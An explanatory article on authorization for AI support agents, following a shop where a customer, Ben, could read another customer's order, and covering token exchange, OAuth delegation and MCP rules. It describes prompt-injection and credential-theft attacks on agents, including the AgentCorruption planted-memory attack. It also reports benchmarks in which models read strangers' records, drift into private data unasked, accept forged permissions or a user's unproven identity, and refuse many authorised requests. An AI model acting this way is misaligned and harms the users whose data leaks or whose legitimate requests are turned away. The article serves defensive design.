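An agent that connects through its maker's account is effectively using a shared service identity, with two extra problems. A key made for the shop's agent could have narrow permissions, but the maker's account has whatever access the maker's job requires. If a payroll manager uses her own account to connect an agent that answers questions about holiday rules, a careless choice of tool could expose salaries. The connected service's log is also more misleading than the shop's, because it may record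 the manager as the person who read them.

Microsoft advises makers to use their own credentials only for low-risk tools or where everybody effectively has access to the service anyway. Its examples are a weather forecast and the support team's phone number for a postcode. If only certain people should see the data, it advises requiring the user to sign in. By that advice, a tool that looks up individual customers' orders should not run on the maker's account.

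By default, the maker decides which kind of credential an agent uses. Administrators can remove the maker credential option for a whole environment, a group of agents and apps that they manage together. According to a Microsoft notice on the website of itelio, an IT services company, the general availability date for this control is 25 August 2026, and the control is off by default. The current documentation likewise describes both kinds of credential as available unless an administrator changes the setting.

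Turning off the maker option immediately switches existing agents in the environment to the user's credentials, and they prompt users to sign in at their next conversation. The restriction also covers stored API keys, so a maker can't get around it by pasting one in. If a user lacks permission for a record, the agent can't fetch it for them. However, scheduled and background agents stop working, which may explain why Microsoft doesn't turn the maker option off by default.

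### A database key that skips the row rules

The shop's order service has no way to apply an ownership check. In the Supabase case, the database could apply one, but the agent's key bypassed it.

Supabase's databases support row-level security. A developer can attach a rule to the orders table that lets a query return a row only if the customer on that row is the logged-in user. The database applies the rule to every query, including one that a model wrote. If Ben's agent requested the entire table under his identity, it would get only his single order. This is object-level authorization inside the database, and it works even if the code in front of the database doesn't check authorization.

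But some jobs, such as a nightly export or a repair after a fault, need to read every row. The `service_role` key exists for these jobs. In the attack that General Analysis described, the developer's coding assistant, Cursor, had this key. The author of the malicious support ticket had no right to the private data, but the database doesn't check who owns the rows when a query uses that role.

A team can therefore write correct row rules, test them successfully as an ordinary user, and then connect an agent that the rules don't apply to. A reviewer can't find this problem by reading the rules alone and also has to know which key the agent holds.

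### AgentCorruption and the default cloud role

On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published *AgentCorruption*, a series of attacks on AgentCore. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which isolates it from other agents. But Cornelißen (2026) reports that the default role's permissions covered every AgentCore resource in the same account and region (one of AWS's geographical divisions).

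The researchers obtained a public-facing agent's credentials by chatting with it. With the default role, they could then list the other agents, download their source code, read users' private conversations and collect stored keys for outside services. They could also call internal agents that were not meant to be public. According to the summary on Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page, they could also delete conversations or hijack them by altering the chat history.

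They had little need to guess identifiers because the role that gave them the data could also list agents and their memory stores, then the users and sessions inside them. They also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory that directed those agents to fetch instructions from an address the attacker controlled. A planted memory can outlast the stolen credentials, which expire within hours.

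AWS told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". Its documentation supports part of that reply. AWS warns that the policies its command-line tool creates for AgentCore are meant for development and testing, grant broad access and are unsuitable for production, so developers should write narrower ones before they release an agent. But developers can easily leave a working default in place, especially if they haven't read the warning.

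Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had separately examined AgentCore's starter toolkit and also found that the automatically created role could be used to reach other agents' memory, which stores their conversations with users. Zenity has a commercial interest in this finding, since Zenity (2025) announced a security product for AgentCore three weeks before the company first reported the problem to AWS. Unit 42 also belongs to a security vendor, but the finding is more credible because two teams reached similar conclusions.

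AWS eventually narrowed the role. Zenity reported how broad it was on 12 January 2026. AWS made the credentials harder to steal in February, but Zenity found the role itself unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, according to Cornelißen, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secrets store.

Agents have broad roles partly because their tasks vary. According to an article from the training organisation SANS, an agent may need to read a database for one task and change a deployment system for the next. A fixed policy has to allow both, so it grants more access than either task needs. AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. These identities could keep one agent out of another's data, but by themselves they wouldn't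 protect Ana's data from Ben when both use the same agent.

### Misusing a credential and stealing it

AgentCorruption began with theft, but Ben never has the shop's key. He misuses it through the agent, so he can do only what the agent's tools allow. Even if the key also permits listing all orders or opening customer profiles, Ben can't do either through `get_order`.

A thief could use all of them, and could also bypass the model and send requests from his own computer as fast as the order service would answer. On AgentCore, the theft turned access to one agent into access to a whole region, because the role had much broader permissions than that agent needed.

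A stolen key may be easier to notice than Ben's requests, because a thief might use it from an unfamiliar network address. An alert administrator can then cancel the key. Ben's requests come from the shop's own servers in the usual format, and cancelling the key to stop them would shut down customer support for everyone.

The main way to prevent credential theft is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment, as Anthropic did with its vault and proxy. The SANS article proposes a similar arrangement, which it calls a credential broker. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside an agent's virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials, and tells developers to choose the role's permissions with that in mind. Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials, but they make no difference to Ben, because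 the agent's software always attaches the current key.

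## How often models make cross-user requests

When the order service answers every request that carries the shop's key, and no code checks whether the order belongs to the customer, only the model can stop Ben from reading Ana's order. It would have to refuse to fetch order 10482 for him but still fetch it for Ana. In 2026, several people measured how well models do this or something similar. Their results range from a model that read a stranger's order every time to models that refused every attack, partly because the tasks they tested were very different.

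### Reading and cancelling a stranger's order

The developer of Verdict, an add-on for the Laravel web framework, ran the test that most resembles the shop. *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, an August 2026 article from the software firm Pixelworx, describes the set-up. The developer built a mock shop, gave an agent tools for looking up and cancelling orders, and asked it to look up and cancel another customer's order. He tried three models, with and without an ownership check in the tools.

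Without the check, Claude Sonnet 5, the frontier model, refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. The title of the developer's write-up, which Pixelworx links to, gives the result as 100 lookups out of 100. With the check, none of the three models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders.

A run of 100 such lookups without a refusal is unlikely to be luck. If the model refused 3 per cent of them, a run like that would happen only about one time in twenty. But the developer was testing his own product in a single mock shop, and another system prompt might produce a different rate. Laravel News' *Ship AI with Laravel* describes a second case, a video tutorial in which the presenter used his own support agent's lookup tool to look up someone else's order and got that customer's data.

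Pixelworx suggests that the cancellation triggered something in the model's training, while the lookup seemed like normal use of the tool. The test doesn't establish why the model treated the two requests differently, but this explanation is plausible. A cancellation obviously harms someone if the wrong person requests it, whereas a lookup changes nothing and is a routine request from honest customers. The number 10482 also doesn't show whose order it is. The model might detect the mistake when Ana's name comes back, but by then the order service has already released the record.

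Of the three models tested, the one with the most safety training leaked the order more consistently than a smaller open-weight model did under the same attack.

The check that stopped the leaks is ordinary code. The developer, who publishes as fissible, also offers a demonstration shop in which a customer, Alice, asks for an order that belongs to Bruno. The tool searches only Alice's orders, so it doesn't find Bruno's order number and rejects the request, regardless of what the model wrote. When Alice asks for every order containing a particular lamp, the search returns hers and omits Bruno's. In the recorded conversation, the model then wrongly described Alice's order as Bruno's, but it had none of his data to disclose.

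A refusal gives the model no information except that the action was not authorised, and a retry runs the same check. According to fissible, Verdict can't protect tools that bypass it, and injected text can still affect which of the customer's own orders the agent chooses.

### Telling the model who is asking

A model has no basis for refusing Ben's request if nothing in its context identifies him or his orders. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better when they have this information.

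The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios at a fictional consulting firm with six staff and two clients. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request for the same file or action, but they differ in one fact, supplied by the surrounding software, that determines whether the request is authorised. A model passes the pair only if it carries out the authorised request and declines the unauthorised one, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

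In 45 of the pairs, a verified user asks the agent for something directly, first with the necessary permission and then without it. This is very close to Ben's attack. In the other 90, the request is in a document that the agent reads. In half of those, the document's author is a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. The other half keep a trusted author and vary the permissions.

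The researchers ran ten models in April and May 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model different amounts of information, with instructions on how to use it. Averaged over all the models and pairs, the results were:

| What the model was told | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about identity or permissions | 59.9% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
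| The sender's identity and each document's author | 45.5% | 63.1% | 20.1% |
| The sender's identity and permissions | 16.7% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| All of these | 14.5% | 62.9% | 49.3% |

In the first row, nothing in the model's input distinguishes the authorised request in a pair from the unauthorised one. The models refused about 40 per cent of unauthorised requests, but they also failed to fulfil almost as many authorised ones. The few pairs in which they handled both requests correctly were due to random variation in their answers.

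On the 45 pairs where the user asks directly, the pass rate rose from 4.9 to 51.8 per cent once the model had a list of the user's permissions. Naming the user without listing any permissions made no significant difference on those pairs. For the shop, this suggests that telling the model it is talking to Ben would help little unless the model also had a list of his orders.

Even when given all the information, the models carried out about one unauthorised request in seven. They also failed to complete more than a third of authorised requests, and this rate barely changed with the information they were given. The researchers examined 500 of these failures. In 22 per cent, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as HR data, without mentioning anyone's permissions. In another 12 per cent, it claimed that an authorisation was missing when the software had not reported this.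 The test's five-turn limit caused some of the other failures. When the models had all the information, the limit accounted for 15 per cent of failures, and excluding those raises the completion rate from 62.9 to 66.7 per cent.

The refusals over sensitive material are consistent with the mock shop result. If models judge a request partly by how sensitive the record seems, they will hesitate to give a salary file even to the department head, but will hand over another customer's order because it seems routine.

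The models behind these averages behaved quite differently. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98 to 100 per cent of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79 per cent of authorised requests but refused 32 per cent of unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 64.4 per cent of pairs. A shop that chose one of the cautious models would keep Ben out fairly well, but it would also turn away many customers asking about their own parcels.

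Siu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if code outside the model blocked every unauthorised call. The pass rate would rise to 63 per cent, and all the remaining failures would be authorised requests that the model did not complete. With this check, telling the model about permissions made little further difference on average.

An attacker may also try to forge permission information. When the researchers put a false source label or a false permission inside a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions.

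The researchers ran each scenario only once per model. When they repeated the benchmark five times on five of the models, a single run differed from the average by about 3 percentage points, a small amount compared with the main effects. Another 45 pairs, set in a hospital, produced the same pattern, although the pass rate for direct requests was lower, at 39.3 per cent with the list of permissions.

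Deployed agents may well resemble the first row of the table. The researchers read the code of four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None passes the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. IronClaw keeps an identifier but drops it before calling the model. OpenClaw omits this information deliberately, because its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. The same design would be a poor fit for a shop with thousands of customers.

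### Asking the user to prove it

A shop could instead have its agent question customers to verify their identity. Tenable's travel agent was instructed to verify identity but still disclosed three strangers' card details. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) looks more closely at what models do when asked to run such a check.

The researchers told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 that the user was one of the model's own developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

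Claude declined because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but added that good answers would show knowledge and could not prove identity. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about topics such as training data and infrastructure. They received detailed answers based on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and both gave the verdict "Verified". Qwen also welcomed the user back. Llama accepted the claim too, and described hidden settings that it claimed to see directly, some of which conflicted with the computer it was running on.

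Only more conversation took place between the rejection and the acceptance. The model set the test and judged the answer by its own criteria, with no employee record or login to check it against. A fluent answer was enough to pass, and an attacker can get one from public documents or another model.

Human support staff can check the answers to security questions against a file. The shop's agent could ask for the postcode on order 10482, but to check the answer, the model would first have to fetch Ana's order, which is the cross-user request the question was supposed to prevent. Ordinary code could compare the postcode without showing the model the order, but then the code would be doing the authentication.

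Abbas and Xu did not show that a false verdict leads to a leak. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether being verified gave the user any new access, both answered that it did not. Llama kept refusing to disclose server names and keys. But these were chats in which the models had no customer records to look up. In an agent, the word "Verified" would stay in the conversation, and the model would process it again before each later tool call. The researchers therefore recommend that a component outside the model supply the user's identity, and that nothing the model writes be able to change it.

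### Overreach without an attacker

An agent may open records it has no right to even when nobody is trying to make it do so. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but it also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

Their benchmark has 648 tasks of this kind in seven domains. Each task offers a sufficient route that stays within bounds and a tempting shortcut that doesn't. The temptation is typically a remark in a tool's output that makes the extra step seem natural, without instructing the agent to take it. A run counts as drift if the agent makes any tool call on a prepared list of violations. The researchers tested 13 models, of which these five show the range:

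| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped most often, with drift rates between 43 and 61 per cent, partly because a model that does very little has few chances to overstep. Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest drift rate but seldom completed its tasks. Most tasks could be completed without overstepping, since at least one run did so on 86 per cent of them. The most common violation was reading too much data, which usually happened early in the run.

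Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against treating its rates as the rates in ordinary use. They kept a task only if models took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, so the benchmark favours tasks that tempt models to take one. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B, which later had the highest drift rate, at 60.5 per cent, and the selection may have contributed to that. People who checked 20 of the tasks by hand judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent. Some of the boundaries rest on professional norms that the tasks don't state, and crossing a boundary doesn't always mean opening another person's record.

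Still, the same thing could happen at the shop. If Ana asks why her parcel is late, the agent might look up other customers' orders on the same van to find out, and its reply to her could include their details. The request to be moved to the top of a list, in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, was about as innocent as Ana's.

### Injected instructions

Susceptibility to indirect prompt injection varies considerably between models. Mellafe Zuvic, who audited the three agent toolkits, also summarised a sweep of 27 models in which the injected text presented unauthorised actions as a necessary step in the user's own task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 per cent of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9 per cent.

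In this sweep, an attempt means that the model issued the forbidden tool call or reproduced a marker string planted to reveal a leak. The sweep ran in a sandbox, so no money moved and no real secret leaked. In a live system, an attempt would become a breach only if the software behind the model executed it, as LangChain did with the redirected payout in his other test.

Models varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted a cross-user request in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98 per cent of trials. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro never did and GLM-5.2 did in 8.7 per cent of trials, but some others did so far more often. The sweep gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups.

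The framing of the injection had a large effect. Gemma 3 12B never followed a crude version of the instruction, but it did so in 57 per cent of trials when the same action seemed to serve the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3 to 46 per cent. A shop that tests its agent only with crude injections could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was an exception, as its rate in Spanish fell from 24 to 4 per cent, though Mellafe Zuvic cautions that formatting problems could explain some of the drop.

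A business might choose the cheaper models for a busy support chat, but he infers this from their cost and has no data on what companies run. His examples are also mostly actions such as payouts and refunds. Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour in the mock shop suggests that models may be less cautious about lookups than payouts. If so, the sweep would understate the risk of cross-user reads, but it didn't test for this difference.

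### Models that refused everything

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from *TRUSTFALL* (April 2026), a small benchmark. It gives an agent access to simulated business systems for IT support, purchasing and email, and runs 30 adversarial scenarios. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 30. GPT-5.4-mini failed three and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed two.

The flagships averaged between 2.3 and 3.5 tool calls per scenario before declining the harmful step, so they were not refusing to work at all. Ten of the scenarios combined individually permitted actions into something forbidden, such as reading HR records and then emailing them out. All four models refused all ten, which is encouraging for the kind of leak that concerns the shop.

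All five failures involved changing or approving something. Both smaller models replaced a supplier's contact address at the request of someone writing from a lookalike domain. GPT-5.4-mini also approved a $62,000 purchase order because a user's name field contained a claim that the user could approve any order. The model repeated that claim as its justification. Customers can fill in similar fields in the shop's order records, including the name and the gift message.

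Thirty scenarios are too few to establish a low failure rate. A model that fails 5% of such scenarios would still pass all 30 about a fifth of the time. *TRUSTFALL* reports no confidence intervals and describes itself as a proof of concept.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in three of these tests. It refused every attack in *TRUSTFALL*, but overstepped in 57 per cent of runs in the drift benchmark, where nobody was attacking it. In the consulting-firm test, when it had no information about permissions, it completed only 32 per cent of authorised requests. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but a model that recognises attacks well can evidently still be poor at judging whose data it may read.

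Published injection results for large commercial models also show progress. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports tests in which the security company Gray Swan adapted its attacks to the model's responses. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, withstood all 200 attempts when it was operating a computer with extended reasoning switched on. In the same setting, attackers had a success rate of 85.7 per cent against the smaller Sonnet 4.5. In coding environments, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. Ben can try as often as he likes, so the single-attempt figure would be the wrong one for the shop to rely on.

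Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single messages with longer conversations across 15 commercial models. Attack success rates ranged from 2 to 65 per cent with one message and from 8 to 88 per cent over several. In longer conversations, the rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but fell for three Amazon models. A customer chat allows several turns, so a test of single messages could overestimate or underestimate the shop's risk.

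Newer models have improved on some of these scores, but the gap between vendors remains wide. In the July 2026 edition of a security index by F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 and Grok 4.3 scored 16.25. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that in August Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Anthropic's engineers still write that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and they also work to limit the damage an agent can do when its defences fail.

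Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 93.08, also read a stranger's order 100 times out of 100. The two results are compatible because resistance to attacks helps little when a request doesn't look like an attack. Ben can use the same words as Ana to ask where order 10482 is.

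## How impersonation and on-behalf-of flows tie a request to the current user

If the agent's request carried a credential that identified Ben, the order service could compare him with the customer on order 10482 and reject the request. The shop's login system has already identified him, so the remaining problem is passing his identity through the agent to the order service without letting Ben or the model alter it.

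Token exchange is the standard way to tie a request to the current user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines it as an extension of OAuth, a widely used framework for giving programs limited access to other systems. A service that has received an access token sends it to an authorization server, which issues a different token for the next service. The specification has been a Proposed Standard since 2020 and contains nothing specific to AI.

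### From Ben's login to the order service

Ben signs in to the shop's website with his password, and the shop's authorization server issues him an access token. The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of labelled facts, called claims, with a digital signature. Decoded, it looks like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub":   "customer-7731",
  "aud":   "https://support.shop.example",
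  "scope": "support:chat orders:read",
  "exp":   1796137200
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, identifies the person the token is about, here by Ben's customer number. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permissions it carries. The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 15:00 UTC on 1 December 2026.

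The website sends Ben's chat message to the support application with this token attached. The application passes the message to the model but keeps the token to itself. When the model returns a `get_order` call, the application can't simply forward Ben's token, because its audience is the support application and the order service should reject it. The application therefore asks the authorization server for an exchange, sending roughly this:

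```
grant_type:     token exchange
subject_token:  Ben's token
resource:       https://orders.shop.example
scope:          orders:read
```

The application also proves its own identity to the authorization server, for example with a secret. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't check this, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. Ben's token can include a `may_act` claim naming a party allowed to act for him, and the server can check that the application is that party.

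If the server approves, it returns a new token:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub":   "customer-7731",
  "aud":   "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp":   1796134030
}
```

The subject is still Ben, but the audience is now the order service, the chat permission has gone, and the token expires at 14:07, five minutes after issue. The application attaches it to the request for the order number that the model wrote. The order service then runs something like this:

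```
claims = verify(token, audience="https://orders.shop.example")
if "orders:read" not in claims.scope:
    return "Forbidden"
order = database.get(order_id)
if order is None or order.customer_id != claims.sub:
    return "Order not found"
return order
```

The `verify` function checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry. If someone changes `customer-7731` to Ana's number, the signature no longer matches and the request fails. The comparison with `claims.sub` is the same check the website's order page already made with `session.customer_id`, but it now runs in the service that holds the records, so the agent can't bypass it.

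The audience and scope limit what else anyone can do with the token. A compromised order service, for instance, couldn't use it to call the payment service as Ben. The application should still avoid requesting several scopes at several services together, because that asks for every scope at every service. One token for reading orders and issuing refunds, valid at both the order and payment services, would cover four combinations of scope and service when the agent needs two.

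The two tokens aren't linked after the exchange. If Ben logs out at 14:03 and the shop cancels his first token, the order token normally keeps working until it expires at 14:07, unless the shop has built a way to cancel both. Giving the order token a short lifetime limits how long it can be used after he logs out.

### Naming the agent as well as the user

The order token above names only Ben, so the order service can't distinguish the agent's request from one that Ben's own browser sent. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The alternative is delegation, in which the token also identifies the program acting for him. The support application sends a second token, the `actor_token`, as evidence of which program that is, and the authorization server can add an actor claim to the token it issues:

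```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub":   "customer-7731",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud":   "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp":   1796134030
}
```

The ownership check is the same under impersonation and delegation, since it uses only the token's subject. Delegation also lets the order service apply a separate rule to the agent. For example, the shop might let Ben change a delivery address on the website but not through the chat, where injected text could trigger the change. Under impersonation, the order service can't tell Ben from the agent, so the authorization server would have to enforce this rule by never giving the agent a token with permission to change orders.

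The audit log shows a larger difference:

| Credential | Log entry for Ben's request |
|---|---|
| Shared key | support-app read order 10530 |
| Impersonation | customer-7731 read order 10530 |
| Delegation | customer-7731, through support-agent, read order 10530 |

If an injected instruction makes an agent with broader permissions cancel Ben's order, the log under impersonation would show that Ben cancelled it, and he would have trouble proving otherwise. RFC 8693 also registers a `client_id` claim, which identifies the program that requested the token. If the order service logs this claim, it could give investigators a clue even under impersonation.

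If the support agent hands a return to a returns agent, which performs its own exchange, the authorization server can nest one actor claim inside the other. The token sent to the order service then names Ben as the subject, the returns agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier one. The standard requires the service to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so the shop can log every agent involved but can't write a rule that rejects requests because an untrusted agent started the chain.

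Products don't yet identify agents in a uniform way. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft from April, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards provide the actor claim but no consistent way to use it across token types or to record what kind of thing the actor is. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) includes decoded tokens that label the actor `ai_agent`, but another vendor's service might not be able to interpret that label.

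### The overlap rule

Okta, which sells identity software, states the general rule for these flows: the effective permission should be the overlap of what the user may do, what the agent may do and what the resource exposes. Written with sets, this is

Effective permission = user ∩ agent ∩ resource

For the shop, four requests from Ben show how each part can rule something out:

| Request | Ben may do it | The agent may do it | The order service offers it | Outcome |
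|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 10530 | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read order 10482 | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Change the address on order 10530 | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Download an invoice for order 10530 | yes | yes | no | refused |

Under the shared key, access doesn't depend on the user's permissions, so the agent can read order 10482. A token exchange can have the same flaw if the authorization server ignores the user's rights when it grants scopes, as happened in Okta's test with a salary database.

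The overlap has to cover individual records as well as scopes. In Ben's case, the scopes overlap only on `orders:read`, which covers Ana's order as well as his. Scopes can express broad differences, such as reading one's own salary or everybody's, but nobody would issue a separate scope for each of 200,000 orders. The authorization server can work out the overlap of scopes, and the order service then has to do the same for records, because it knows who owns them.

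### Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow

Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, has an on-behalf-of flow that is older than RFC 8693 and follows nearly the same steps, but with a different request format. An application receives a token whose audience is that application, authenticates to Entra ID, submits the token in a field called `assertion`, and asks for a token for the next service. The request uses an older grant type for JWTs instead of the token-exchange grant type, and includes an extra field that requests on-behalf-of treatment, so code written for one format won't work with the other unchanged.

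The new token identifies the user and lists delegated permissions. It also names the application that requested it, but in an ordinary client claim (`azp` or `appid`, depending on the token version) instead of a nested actor claim. A service can therefore log both the user and the application, as it can with delegation.

Delegated permissions follow the overlap rule. If an application has the delegated permission to read all files in Microsoft Graph, the company's main data API, it can read only the files that the signed-in user can open. A similarly named application permission works without a signed-in user and covers the whole organisation's files. An administrator who confuses the two when setting up an agent could give it far more access than intended.

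The flow accepts only tokens that represent a user, not tokens that represent only an application, so the shop's nightly agent for late parcels would need some other credential. The application in the middle also can't prompt the user. If company policy requires a second login factor before the new token is released, Entra ID returns an error, and the application has to send the user back through the sign-in screen. An agent that ignores this error will seem broken to the user.

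### User attributes as AWS session tags

Some data stores don't accept OAuth tokens. DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, requires AWS credentials and checks them against AWS policies. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how to add facts about the user to those credentials as session tags, which are labels attached to a temporary login.

In the example, an agent answers questions from the sales and finance departments. When an employee signs in, a function adds the employee's department to the signed tokens. AgentCore checks the access token before any of the agent's code runs, and rejects anyone from another department. The agent's software then sends a second token, the ID token, to AWS's Security Token Service. This service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, copies the department into a session tag, and returns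 credentials that last 15 minutes.

The database policy compares the tag with the partition key, which DynamoDB uses to group records. The table groups records by department, so a sales employee's credentials can't fetch a finance record, whatever query the agent sends. The agent's own role has no access to the database and can only request these temporary credentials. That role is much narrower than the default role Zenity found on the same platform. If the administrator forgets to permit session tags, the tag is missing and the database denies access.

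AWS calls the credentials user-scoped, but in this example they restrict an employee only to a department. A sales employee could still step through every sales record, and the policy would permit each request. To restrict Ben to his own orders, the shop would have to group its table by customer number and put that number in the tag. AWS notes that the pattern works with any custom claim, which could be a customer number.

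For outside services, the same article uses an RFC 8693 token exchange. When an employee asks about sales opportunities in Salesforce, AgentCore's identity component sends Salesforce evidence of the employee's identity. Salesforce matches the employee's permanent identifier to one of its accounts and returns a token for that account. Salesforce's sharing rules then determine which records come back, and the agent's query contains no department filter. The configuration sets the actor token to "None", which makes this impersonation. Salesforce treats the request as the employee's, and its records may not show that an agent was involved.

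The component also limits whose token the agent can request. AgentCore gives the agent a workload token that binds it to the employee who signed in, which the agent must present to start the exchange. If the model writes another employee's name into a tool call, the workload token doesn't change.

### Crossing into another company's system

The exchange from Ben's token to the order token is simple because the shop runs both services and the authorization server they share. Suppose the shop's staff also use an assistant that reads support tickets in a system run by another company. That company has its own authorization server, which won't accept the shop's tokens. Usually, each employee approves the assistant's access to their ticketing account on a consent screen. The shop's identity provider, which handles staff logins, receives no record of that approval.

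*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), usually shortened to ID-JAG and marketed as Cross-App Access, proposes a different approach. The ticketing company must already trust the shop's identity provider for staff logins. When an employee signs in to the assistant, the identity provider issues an ID token. The assistant sends the token back to the identity provider and requests a grant addressed to the ticketing company's authorization server. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy and, if the policy allows the request, signs a grant that names the employee, the assistant and the permitted scopes.

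The assistant then presents the grant to the ticketing company, along with the credentials it holds there. The ticketing company's server checks that it is the grant's intended recipient and that the grant names this assistant. The server then finds the employee's local account, applies its own policy and issues its own access token, possibly with fewer permissions than the grant allows. Either company can therefore refuse the request, and the employee never sees a second consent screen.

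An access token can remain valid long after the grant used to obtain it expires. In the draft's sample messages, the grant lasts five minutes and the token lasts a day. If the ticketing company used those illustrative values and didn't cancel the token, an employee who lost their job at noon could keep access until the next morning.

ID-JAG also does not fully specify delegation. The grant may contain an actor claim, but the draft gives no rules for checking an actor token or deciding whether to include the claim. It warns that a client might combine a real user's token with an unrelated actor's token to exaggerate what the actor may do. Okta's product goes further than the draft requires by naming the agent in its tokens.

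The shop couldn't use ID-JAG for its own order service, because the draft forbids an identity provider from issuing access tokens in return for its own grants within the same domain. Ordinary token exchange covers that case.

ID-JAG is still a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group. Version 04 is dated 21 May 2026 and was set to expire on 22 November. Such drafts last at most six months before they need renewing or replacing, and they may change in the meantime. Companies have adopted ID-JAG anyway, mainly through the Model Context Protocol.

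### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Agents often reach their tools through MCP servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. Version 2026-07-28 came out on the date in its name, and the identity vendor WorkOS (2026) described it as current in September.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to name the MCP server it will use whenever it requests a token. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. WorkOS writes that many developers still skip both steps, although naming the server has been required since June 2025.

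The protocol also forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another API to use a separate token issued by that API's authorization server. Otherwise the order service would have to accept tokens meant for other services, and any service that received Ben's token could use it to read his orders.

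If the shop puts `get_order` behind an MCP server, Ben's token therefore stops at that server. The server can exchange it for an order token that names him, but the token rules require only that the second token be separate, not that it name the user. A server could check Ben's token correctly and then call the order service with the shop's shared key, which would still let him enumerate orders. The specification tells servers to take all necessary steps to avoid returning data to unauthorised parties, but leaves those steps to the developer.

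Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), an analysis of the version's release candidate, makes the broader point that the specification still does not cover agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation or auditing.

Authorization in MCP is also optional. The token rules apply to servers reached over the web, while a server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment. On Ana's laptop, those would probably be her own. If a shop runs the same kind of server on its own computers for every customer, the environment is likely to contain one shared key.

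An optional extension adds ID-JAG to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the extension was stable. According to the MCP project, Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Claude and Visual Studio Code were among the first clients. The project lists Atlassian, Figma, Linear and Supabase among the servers. Atlassian described its support as a private beta, in which it checks the grant and then issues its own token with limited scopes. The extension is never on by default, so an MCP connection alone doesn't show that a company uses it.

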